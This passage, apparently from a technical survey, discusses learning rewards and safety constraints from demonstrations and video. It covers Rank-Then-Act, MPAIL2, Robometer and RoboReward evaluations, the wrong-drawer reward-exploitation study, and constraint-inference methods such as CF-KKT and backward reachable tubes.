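*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole stretch of play instead of each frame. It trains a vision-language model to reorder shuffled clips of expert video, with only the first frame left in place, then freezes the model and uses it as the scorer. As a game-playing program practises, the scorer receives a shuffled copy of the program's last 15 frames at regular intervals. The reward is the rank correlation between the scorer's order and the true one, which ranges from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a reversed one. With four frames, swapping the last two gives 0.8.

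The program received no success signal, but it was usually itself a vision-language model with the goal in its written instructions. The table shows how often it completed three levels of the Game Boy puzzle Catrap and the opening level of the action game Kirby. The third row is for a program rewarded only for finishing the level.

| Source of reward | Catrap 2 | Catrap 4 | Catrap 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
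| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | Not tested |
| Finishing the level | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act, scorer trained on robot-arm videos | 100% | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| Rank-Then-Act, scorer trained on videos of sofa assembly | 100% | 7% | 20% | 0% |

On the puzzle levels, the scorer's frequent feedback was more useful than the reward for reaching the real goal, where a beginner seldom finishes and so seldom gets that reward. On Kirby, the reward for reaching the real goal was far better.

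The last two rows are the most informative about goals. Maksyuta and colleagues present them as evidence that the scorer generalises, and it clearly does, but videos of robot arms and sofas don't show what a Catrap player wants. The reward probably favours play whose order a viewer can reconstruct over wandering back and forth, and on these levels play with a clear order often leads to the exit. Each figure comes from only three to five training runs, so the differences between scorers on levels 4 and 6 may be partly luck.

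On Meta-World, Rank-Then-Act did worse than methods that added an adversarial reward, partly because it sometimes gave high scores to plausible-looking failures.

### Learning on a real arm in forty minutes

IRL has rarely worked on real robots, because the learner has to find a reward and a policy at the same time. This can take thousands of attempts. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, cut the number to under two hundred with a system called MPAIL2. It starts with untrained networks and has no rewards, simulator or recorded actions. Its parts all learn while the arm practises:

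- **Encoder:** This turns the camera images, joint positions and other readings into a list of 512 numbers, $z_t$.
- **Dynamics model:** This predicts the next list from the present one and an action. It learns together with the encoder, by predicting what follows the arm's own movements up to seven steps ahead.
- **Reward:** This gives a number to each change from $z$ to $z'$. Training raises it for changes in the demonstrations and lowers it for changes that the arm has produced.
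- **Value:** This estimates the total reward that will follow from taking an action in a given state.
- **Policy:** This suggests sequences of actions for the planner to consider.
- **Planner:** This chooses what the arm does.

The reward function $r$ maximises

$$E_{\text{demo}}[r(z,z')]-E_{\text{robot}}[r(z,z')]-\beta\,G(r),$$

where $G$ is a penalty that stops the reward from changing too sharply between similar states. The second average covers everything the arm has done since training began. If it covered only recent attempts, the reward would fade to a constant as the arm improved, as it does in GAIL.

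About ten times a second, the planner makes up 512 short plans, of which the policy suggests about 25. It uses the dynamics model to predict where each plan leads, and scores it by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\gamma^k\, r(z_{t+k},z_{t+k+1})+\gamma^7 Q(z_{t+7},a_{t+7}),$$

the predicted rewards for seven steps plus the estimated value of what comes after. It keeps the 64 best plans, makes up new ones like them, and repeats this five times before the arm moves.

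Han and colleagues did more than 96 training runs on real robot arms, including those for comparison methods. A person operated the arm to demonstrate each task 10 or 15 times, and MPAIL2 received the camera images and readings of the arm's own state, but not the commands. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. "Best" is the most successful version saved during training, and "last" is the final one.

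| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | Behaviour cloning | Reinforcement learning with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block over a line | 100% | 62% | 94% | 0% |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| Push a block, demonstrations on video only | 63% | 59% | 26% | 0% |

With MPAIL2, the arm learned to pick up and place the block in under 40 minutes, including the time to reset the block and update the networks. Even though cloning used the recorded actions, an arm trained that way often went through the rest of the motion with an empty gripper after missing the block. MPAIL2 made the same mistake at first, but after about ten minutes of practice it began to go back and try again.

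The zeros for reinforcement learning reflect the short training time. The method received rewards and recorded actions, but when it had to pick up the block, it never touched the block and so rarely got a reward. Earlier researchers usually gave it a pretrained vision network, and probably more practice. In simulation, when it received the block's exact position, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 88% for MPAIL2.

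The best scores also make MPAIL2 look better than it would be in practice. Han and colleagues found the best version by testing the saved ones and labelling each attempt as a success or failure. They never used these labels in training, and they chose versions of the other practising methods in the same way, but a user without labels would not know when to stop training. On block pushing, the final version of MPAIL2 did much worse than cloning. Results also varied between runs. When the researchers trained the arm from scratch to carry the block in the opposite direction, the best versions averaged only 53%.

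For the test in the last row, the demonstrations consisted only of video from a camera fixed beside the robot's table. This test is the closest of the four to learning from an ordinary recording, but the video showed the same arm that had to learn the task, not a person.

Removing the planner lowered the best success rate to 64% on pushing and 16% on picking up. With the dynamics model removed too, the arm never succeeded. In simulation, the planner was most useful early on, when the reward was changing quickly. After 200 rounds of training, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 36% for the policy acting alone, but after 500 rounds its success rate was 34%, compared with 63% for the policy.

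The encoder also had to learn without the reward. When the reward and value shaped it too, in four of five simulated runs it mapped all the demonstrations to nearly the same point for part of the training. The reward then couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the arm's own attempts.

### What the robot's success proves

An 82% success rate shows that the inferred reward was good enough to teach this arm this task, but not that MPAIL2 recovered what the person operating the arm wanted. As with Abbeel and Ng's method, a learner can do well by the expert's standard with weights quite different from the expert's. MPAIL2's reward also depends on the learner's history, because it is trained to separate the demonstrations from whatever the arm has done so far. Two arms that make different mistakes will generally end up with different rewards, even from the same demonstrations.

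Han and colleagues did examine the reward itself, using recordings of a real arm pushing a block. Attempts received higher rewards when the block finished nearer the goal. However, untrained reward networks produced correlations of similar size, some positive and some negative, because almost anything computed from a picture of the table depends on where the block is. Training reliably gave the correlation the right sign, but its size is little evidence that the reward tracks the task.

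They also compared MPAIL2's reward, which depends on changes of state, with one that depends on states and actions. Both taught a simulated arm equally well, so leaving out the actions did no harm, at least in this task. Late in training, only the reward for changes of state still tended to rank better attempts higher, with a rank correlation of 0.27 against 0.00 for the other. By then the arm was acting much like the demonstrator, so only the results of its actions still distinguished good attempts from bad ones.

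None of these tasks required the arm to learn which dangers the operator would have avoided, because the researchers confined it to a safe region of space where it could try anything.

A stronger test would be to give the finished reward to a different learner, as Fu and colleagues did with their injured "ant". Han and colleagues didn't do this, but they reused trained networks for a new task. With new demonstrations, an arm that had learned to push a block one way took about 20 minutes to reach its best performance at pushing it the other way, compared with 50 minutes for an arm that started from scratch. The benefit was about the same when the researchers transferred only the encoder and the dynamics model and trained the other networks from scratch. The arm reused its model of how blocks move and learned a new reward from the new demonstrations.

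## Do rewards learned from video measure the goal or signs that go with it?

Suppose someone asks a robot to wipe a stain off a table. The robot sweeps a rag across the table and stops, but the stain is still there. A reward that measured the goal would stay at zero. One that measured the rag's movement, the time elapsed or the similarity to videos of successful wiping would rise, much as if the table were clean. This example comes from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which surveys and tests reward models, networks that score how well a recorded attempt achieves a task.

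In a video of successful wiping, the rag moves, time passes and the stain shrinks, all at the same time. A network that learns only from such videos can use any of the three to predict progress, and more videos of the same kind won't show which one matters. The pleasant flower and the dangerous tile raised the same problem, since both fitted all the observed behaviour. Methods that turn frame order into a reward are especially vulnerable to it, because they count later frames as progress whether or not the stain has shrunk. Showing the network one frame at a time withholds the elapsed time, but the network can still get a rough idea of it from the position of the rag.

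### What goes into a general reward model

Most of the rewards in the previous section were for a single task. In 2026 several groups trained reward models that take images and a written instruction as input and can score many tasks. Three of these projects started from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL but added different things to the videos of success.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, added the least information to their recordings. They took demonstrations by robots and people from 24 collections, picked eleven evenly spaced frames from each demonstration, and labelled them in order from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The only other label was a description of the task. They then trained separate models to estimate progress, compare two frames and judge whether the task was complete. Training cut the average error in estimated progress from 0.378 to 0.302, but raised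 accuracy at judging completion only from 69.2% to 69.4%, so the model learned almost nothing new from the order of the frames about when a task is done.

The progress model raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9% when used as the reward for practice in simulation. The simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward, so a difference this small may be luck. The model was more useful for choosing which attempts to copy. On four real tasks, learning from the attempts it scored highly improved robots' performance by 12 to 80 percentage points.

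Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, added failures, many of them without filming anything new. They used language models to write instructions that a successful video would not satisfy. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished, and included real attempts, good and bad, that people had scored. Their model, RoboReward, grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5.

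In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Robometer, on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. It learns to estimate progress from frame order, and also to pick the better of two recordings. The worse one may be a failed attempt, a video of some other task, or a successful video with part played backwards. Using a failed attempt requires someone to know that it failed, but not to say how far it got.

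### How accurate the grades are

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings whose grades a person had checked. RoboReward's larger version was off by 0.67 grades on average, slightly better than the best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, was off by 0.91. Both of these other models date from 2025. When the researchers left out the added failures, made by rewriting instructions and shortening videos, the error of RoboReward's smaller version rose from 0.85 to 1.45, even though its training still included the real failures.

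They also used the grades to train a real robot arm, which started with a 10% success rate at opening a drawer. Its success rate rose to 80% with RoboReward's grades, 90% with a person's and 45% with Gemini's. On a harder task, moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the rates were 50%, 75% and 10% respectively. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, but most of the gaps are large.

Gemini made some surprisingly basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the first video, it wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled the box. It recognised the objects but described the usual outcome instead of what happened.

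In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They took this as a reason to trust accuracy on a fixed set of recordings. But a success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so it can't show whether training has made some of them more common.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this question using a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of several, with the upper drawer already partly open. The arm succeeded if it pulled the middle drawer out by at least 54 mm. If it failed but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm, this counted as a wrong-object failure.

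The researchers trained the arm from the same starting policy with different rewards and tested each resulting policy on 512 starting positions. The reward models received only pictures and the instruction, while the researchers read the true outcome from the simulator. The table gives the starting rates and the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
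| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |

Training with Robometer raised the arm's success rate from 17% to 27%, but also made it much more likely to open the wrong drawer. All five training runs showed both effects. The rate of wrong-object failures was 9.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true reward (95% interval about 5 to 13). An engineer who checked only the success rate would have missed these failures and concluded that the reward was working.

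The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training in simulation with Robometer, and 10% after training with the true reward.

Robometer had learned to recognize a drawer being opened, but not to match the drawer to the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

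### Why optimisation finds errors that a test set misses

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on this task. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. Between a success and a wrong-drawer attempt, it does so only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The overall figure hides this because just 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer. In most of the others, the arm achieved very little, and Robometer ranked successes above these about 91% of the time:

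$$0.17\times0.54+0.83\times0.91=0.85.$$

A test set has a fixed mixture of failures, but training changes the mixture. Luo and colleagues describe the change with a standard result about policies that maximise a reward while paying a penalty for departing from their starting behaviour. The best such policy produces each attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{k\,r(\tau)},$$

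where $r$ is the learned reward and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. When $k$ is small, any kind of attempt becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and about 0.18 for the rest. If we simplify by giving every attempt its group's average score and set $k=2$, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The real changes were of similar size. Wrong-drawer failures became more common, despite scoring slightly below successes, because Robometer scored them well above attempts that did very little, which were the most common outcome.

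With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring attempts come to dominate. In some of the researchers' other experiments, these attempts failed because they involved the wrong object. Success also fell in those experiments, which makes this kind of failure easier to notice.

Luo and colleagues also used this explanation to predict the results of a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy chose between the cubes by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore expected training to increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

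One can therefore check a reward before using it by collecting a few hundred attempts from the starting policy, labelling the wrong-object failures and seeing whether they score higher than the attempts they could replace. This check gave the right answer in all nine studies, though the researchers made two of the predictions after training. It can find only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

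They also found a way to fix this. After each simulated attempt, a program put every object not named in the instruction back in its starting place and redrew the pictures, and Robometer scored those instead. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. The fix needs a simulator and a list of which objects matter. With an ordinary video, working out which objects matter is part of the watcher's task.

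### Attempts that stall, go wrong or come undone

Liang, Lin and colleagues built a test, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots were running learned policies, so their failures and half-finished attempts happened naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone. If a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the true score drops to zero.

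The researchers tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models. The table shows some of them on four measures:

- **Time** is the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful videos, a common measure of quality.
- **Ranking** is how well the final scores put attempts at the same task in order, where 1 is perfect.
- **Setbacks** balances missed setbacks against false alarms, where 1 is perfect.
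- **False credit** is the share of 34 failed attempts that scored at least as high as a typical success. In these, the robot made the right motions without the right effect, or broke part of the instruction.

| Model | Time | Ranking | Setbacks | False credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Large Reward Model (progress) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 56% |
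| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 6% |

The clock beats every model on the first measure, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model has learned the goal. RoboReward scored 0.81 on that measure but only 0.07 on setbacks.

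The best models were good at judging finished attempts. Given several attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete one 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer scored highest were all full successes. That is good enough for choosing which recordings a robot should copy. Robometer's low rate of false credit is less reassuring, because it amounts to three attempts out of 34 and the drawer experiment shows that Robometer can do much worse on one kind of failure.

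No model tracked setbacks reliably. General-purpose models often detected when a robot dropped something, but hardly ever detected when it put an object in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless you check the instruction. In recordings where progress stalled or was reversed, nearly two thirds of the models usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

The Large Reward Model is an exception. It did badly because its score stayed the same on 73% of the steps where the task changed, so tracking elapsed time can't explain its poor results. These results are poor evidence about what models learn from frame order, because a model's score may also stay the same when the robots and scenes are unfamiliar.

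### How much failures and comparisons repair

Robometer's developers can reasonably reply that the fault lies in the training data and that they have already corrected much of it. They trained versions of their model with and without the additions and tested them on 976 new recordings. The last column is the average difference in final score between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

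| Training | Time | Ranking | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The version in the first row comes closest to learning from success alone. It correlated almost perfectly with time but barely separated success from failure. The additions doubled its ranking score and quadrupled the gap between success and failure, but hardly changed the correlation with time.

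The full Robometer also led to better policies. A real arm trained with it improved from 20% to 85% on one task, compared with 55% for RoboReward, which often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object. But when Luo and colleagues tested the same full version on the drawers, it still rewarded the wrong drawer, even though it had learned from failures, comparisons and mismatched instructions. One likely reason is that its mismatched videos usually showed a different task altogether, which is much easier to reject than the right action on the wrong object.

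More detailed labels may help. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 124,354 simulated attempts, of which 85,969 failed. For 29,500 attempts, they recorded what went wrong, when, and whether the robot recovered. A language model wrote most of these labels, and human reviewers agreed with them 82% of the time. The researchers then trained one reward model to predict progress and success, and another to predict the type of failure as well. They used each to train policies on five tasks. The first raised the average success rate from 38.0% to 40.0%, and the second, which subtracted points for predicted failures, raised it to 50.6%.

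Both models had learned from the same failed attempts, and the first was slightly more accurate about progress. The improvement therefore came from information about what had gone wrong. The simulator's own success signal gave only 40.8%, probably because it came at the end of an attempt and could not show which step had failed. All five tasks came from the simulator that had supplied the training recordings, so the result doesn't show that the model would detect failures elsewhere.

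The reply is convincing as a way to build better reward models, but it supports the point that recordings of success alone are not enough. In the middle row of Robometer's table, the recordings were still all successes. The improvement came from written instructions and the rule that a video played backwards is worse than the original, both of which people added. The results in the last row required someone to identify the failures, and *RoboFailAtlas* required a description of each one.

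An ordinary recording of people has no such labels, though it may contain some of the same information. Someone who wipes a table and still sees the stain will usually wipe it again. A learner that assumes people stop when they have what they want could infer from the second wipe that moving the rag was not the goal. It would need recordings that include the failed first attempt, which demonstrations chosen for their success usually leave out.

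## Can dangers be learned from recordings in which nobody is harmed?

Someone who fails to wipe a stain off a table can try again, but serious accidents are rarer and harder to repeat. Competent people keep away from cliff edges and hot stoves, so ordinary recordings contain plenty of avoidance and almost no harm. An observer has to use what people avoided to infer what would have hurt them.

### When avoidance is evidence

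The two-step detour in the berry film is good evidence of danger because the figure took a longer route to avoid the tile. If the route over the tile had instead taken nine steps and the clear route five, the figure would usually have chosen the clear route whether or not the tile was dangerous.

As before, the rationality is 1 and the tile's penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The figure takes the five-step route with probability 0.982 if the tile is harmless, and almost certainly if it is dangerous. Seeing this trip once therefore raises the probability of danger only from 0.50 to 0.505. A watcher would need to see about 117 such trips to learn as much as from one detour of two steps.

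In general, if crossing would have saved $d$ steps and the possible penalty is $c$, one avoidance multiplies the odds of danger by

$$\frac{1+e^{\beta d}}{1+e^{\beta(d-c)}}.$$

| Steps saved by crossing | Chance of avoiding a harmless tile | Chance of avoiding a dangerous tile | Probability of danger after one avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.999999 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.67 |
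| 2 | 0.12 | 0.9997 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

The best recordings for learning about a hazard show an agent that had a strong reason to take the dangerous action but didn't. A large number of other recordings is a poor substitute. For example, a thousand videos of people cleaning kitchens without drinking the bleach are weak evidence that bleach is poisonous, because people would have little reason to drink it while cleaning even if it were safe.

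Even when a detour is informative, learning from it may depend on someone having marked the danger beforehand. In *Robot navigation from human demonstration*, Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment (2019) taught a wheeled robot by driving it around a mock village. The driver normally kept to the edge of the road but drove onto the grass to avoid areas that might contain explosives. These twelve demonstrations were informative because leaving the road went against the driver's usual preference. But the researchers had already marked the danger zones on the robot's map, so the robot didn't have to learn where the zones were, only how to weigh them against other features of the ground.

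### A goal learned without its dangers

An early experiment in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) showed how badly learning can go when every demonstration is a success. An agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some cells were unsafe and had low rewards. At each step, the agent had a 20% chance of moving at random instead of as intended.

The researchers gave Abbeel and Ng's algorithm 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The learned reward was high at the goal but hardly differed between the unsafe cells and their neighbours. An agent that followed it had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert.

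The expert's own figure suggests that the 10,000 clean demonstrations were not a fair sample of its behaviour. If someone kept only the successful runs, they removed the accidents, along with any sign of how the expert behaved near the unsafe cells.

Zhou and Li addressed this by writing a rule that limited the chance of entering an unsafe cell. A program checked each new policy against the rule and produced examples of how the policy could break it, which the learner then treated as behaviour to avoid. With the limit set at 20%, the final policy entered unsafe cells 19.0% of the time, and its reward function gave those cells low values. But Zhou and Li had to name the unsafe cells in the rule, so the learner did not discover them.

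### Inferring what is forbidden

Inverse constraint learning treats a danger as a constraint, a set of states that the agent will not enter at any price. Unlike IRL, it takes the reward as known and looks for the constraint, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains. In the berry film, it would work like this:

1. Start with the task reward, which is −1 for each step and a fixed amount for the berry, and assume that nothing is forbidden.
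2. Plan the best route. This is the three-step route over the dark tile.
3. Compare it with the film. The figure took five steps, so it passed up a route that would have paid 2 more.
4. Conclude that something on the three-step route is forbidden.
5. Add the likeliest culprit to the constraint and plan again, until the best permitted route matches the film.

If the short route includes several tiles that the long one does not, the fourth step can't show which of them is forbidden. Trips between other places help, because any tile the figure crosses on those trips must be allowed.

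Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe the general procedure for $K$ tasks that share one constraint. A learner trains on each task under the current constraint. The program then picks the constraint $c$ that penalises the learners most, compared with the experts:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^E,c)\Big],$$

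where $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$, $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's, and $J(\pi,c)$ is the total penalty that a policy can expect. In practice, a network learns to tell the states that learners visit from those in the demonstrations.

The inference depends on knowing the correct task reward. If the agent took the detour because of the pleasant flower, a watcher who has been told that only steps and berries matter will still conclude that the tile is forbidden. Ordinary videos of people do not include a description of what those people care about.

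A constraint also doesn't specify how bad a danger is, so it can't represent an agent that would risk a deep trench for one goal but not for another. That difference made the agent's jumps informative in the experiments on infants.

### Learning limits from safe demonstrations

The most direct recent test is *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). Its method, CF-KKT, starts with the task reward and safe demonstrations with the actions recorded, and learns from these a model that predicts the results of actions. It then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and predicts how much reward the altered version would have earned. If the altered version would have earned more than the original, CF-KKT treats the altered version as probably forbidden.

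Suppose that the demonstrator always does the best it can within the constraint, and that some other sequence of actions, followed by the best permitted continuation, would earn more reward. If every step of that sequence were permitted, the demonstrator could have followed it and done better, which contradicts the assumption. At least one step must therefore be forbidden, though we can't tell which one from this argument. CF-KKT trains its constraint network to give the whole sequence a high average score, so it also marks some harmless steps as forbidden.

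CF-KKT also infers limits from the demonstrations themselves. If the demonstrator could raise the total reward by slightly changing an action but doesn't, a limit is probably preventing the change.

Zhang and colleagues first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes with hidden unsafe regions. They marked the 15% of positions that each method rated most dangerous and compared them with the true unsafe region. The overlap, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Because the share was fixed at 15%, the methods didn't have to decide how much of the maze was dangerous.

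The researchers then used five simulated robots with hidden limits on speed, position or the movement of a joint. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 on which the trained robot broke its limit. For the last column, they replaced the exact reward with a network trained to predict it.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, exact reward | CF-KKT, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
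| Ant, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT cut violations by 35% to 97%. This is strong evidence that safe demonstrations can reveal limits when the watcher knows what the agent was trying to achieve. The constraint network learned only from safe data, but the final policies also learned from the possibly unsafe recordings after the network had filtered them.

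The last column is more relevant to pure observation. A reward that was only approximately right gave worse results for every robot, and for two of them the results were worse than with ICSDICE. Results improved when the researchers also trained the reward network to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state and action, but a watcher could do this only if they already knew the true reward.

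*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a more cautious method called SafeQIL. While the learner practises, a network estimates how likely each state is to belong to the demonstrations. The learner loses reward in unfamiliar states, and SafeQIL caps the value of actions there at roughly the value of a similar demonstrated step. The learner has access to the task reward but not to the costs of unsafe behaviour, and the method doesn't try to identify what is forbidden.

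The researchers collected 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks from people using a keyboard. The people incurred no safety costs. The table compares SafeQIL with a learner that pursued the task reward without information about safety.

| Task | Safety cost, reward only | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Task reward, SafeQIL | Task reward, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
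| Circle inside boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL was much safer than a learner that pursued only the reward, but on the button and pushing tasks it achieved almost nothing and still often broke the limits. Part of the difficulty is that an unfamiliar state may be dangerous or may just be somewhere the people had no reason to go, so a learner that avoids every unfamiliar state gives up safe ways of doing the task.

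### Inferring the reward and the constraint together

An observer who knows neither the reward nor the constraint has to infer both from the same behaviour. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tried this on a 6 × 6 grid with grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Half of the simulated agents liked walking on grass and half liked rocks, but none could enter the water. The program received 20 paths, with no labels showing which kind of agent had produced each one.

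The program repeats three steps. It estimates which group each path belongs to, adjusts each group's reward by maximum entropy, and then considers forbidding tiles that nobody visited. If $C$ is the set of forbidden tiles, a permitted path $\tau$ has probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\text{ avoiding }C}e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

Forbidding another unvisited tile removes paths from the sum, which makes the recorded paths more probable. The program repeatedly forbids the tile that increases this probability most, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

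The program found the water tiles, but it also wrongly forbade several ordinary tiles that nobody had visited, including one in the top right of the grid.

The berry example shows why this can happen. With 20 films of the two-step detour, forbidding the dark tile raises the log-probability of the recordings by about 42. If the clear route is four steps shorter, the gain is only 0.36. Forbidding an unvisited tile that agents could have crossed always brings some gain, so the result depends on the threshold. Shah and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the limited coverage of their recordings, and more varied trips would have shown that some of those tiles were harmless.

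Even the correct answers don't resolve the earlier ambiguity. The water in this grid was impassable, like the solid block in the berry film, so the program had found where agents could not go rather than what would harm them. The program could also separate rewards from constraints partly because each reward depended on only four types of ground. If every tile could have its own reward, a very negative reward would explain why agents avoided a tile just as well as a prohibition would.

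*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoCoRL, a method that does not infer the reward. It starts from demonstrations that are known to be safe, by agents that may want different things. If the total danger is a weighted sum of known features and must stay below a limit, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. For example, if one safe driver changes lanes four times per trip and another never does, a policy halfway between them on every feature must also be within the limit.

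CoCoRL lets a new agent do anything within the range of these mixtures. In a driving simulation, it learned safe behaviour, while alternatives based on IRL often learned unsafe policies. The guarantee that behaviour within the range is safe is valuable, but it doesn't identify dangers, because behaviour outside the range may be dangerous or just undemonstrated. Somebody also has to vouch for the safety of the demonstrations.

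### The tree and the braking distance

Qadri and colleagues proved that even when a method finds exactly the states that careful agents refuse to enter, these are generally not the states in which harm occurs.

Their example is a car driving through a forest. The *failure set* consists of the states in which the car has hit a tree. The larger *backward reachable tube* contains every state from which nothing the driver does can guarantee avoiding a tree, such as when the car is a metre from one and heading straight for it at high speed.

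A driver who never hits a tree also never enters the tube, since a crash could then follow. A driver who stays out of the tube never hits a tree, because the trees are part of it. Aiming to avoid the trees and aiming to avoid the tube therefore lead to the same best policies, so no number of safe recordings can show which aim the driver has.

The researchers then worked out what the usual learning procedure finds. In the ideal case, the score that the network gives to a state $s$ is

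$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite where the unconstrained learner goes and the expert never does. If the expert visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the forbidden region is exactly the tube. Real drivers leave many safe places unvisited, and the formula would forbid those too, which is the mistake Shah's program made on the grid.

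This is a precise version of the ledge-and-drop problem. Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube to learning a value rather than a reward.

The difference matters when what is learned from one agent is applied to another that moves differently. Suppose a tree has fallen across a narrow road, and at a certain speed a lorry needs 40 metres to stop while a small car needs 15. Recordings of careful lorry drivers never show them travelling at that speed within 40 metres of the tree. A car that treated doing so as forbidden would start braking 25 metres too early. That is only inconvenient here, but in a crowded place the same mistake could rule out every route.

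The reverse case, in which a lorry uses a constraint learned from a car, can be dangerous. A watcher would learn a margin of 15 metres from recordings of the car. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a sufficiently agile agent can safely guide a clumsier one if the clumsier one plans its whole path, taking into account how it moves. A lorry that did this would brake in time. But if its safety system only checked whether its next state was forbidden, the lorry would react at 15 metres, too late to stop.

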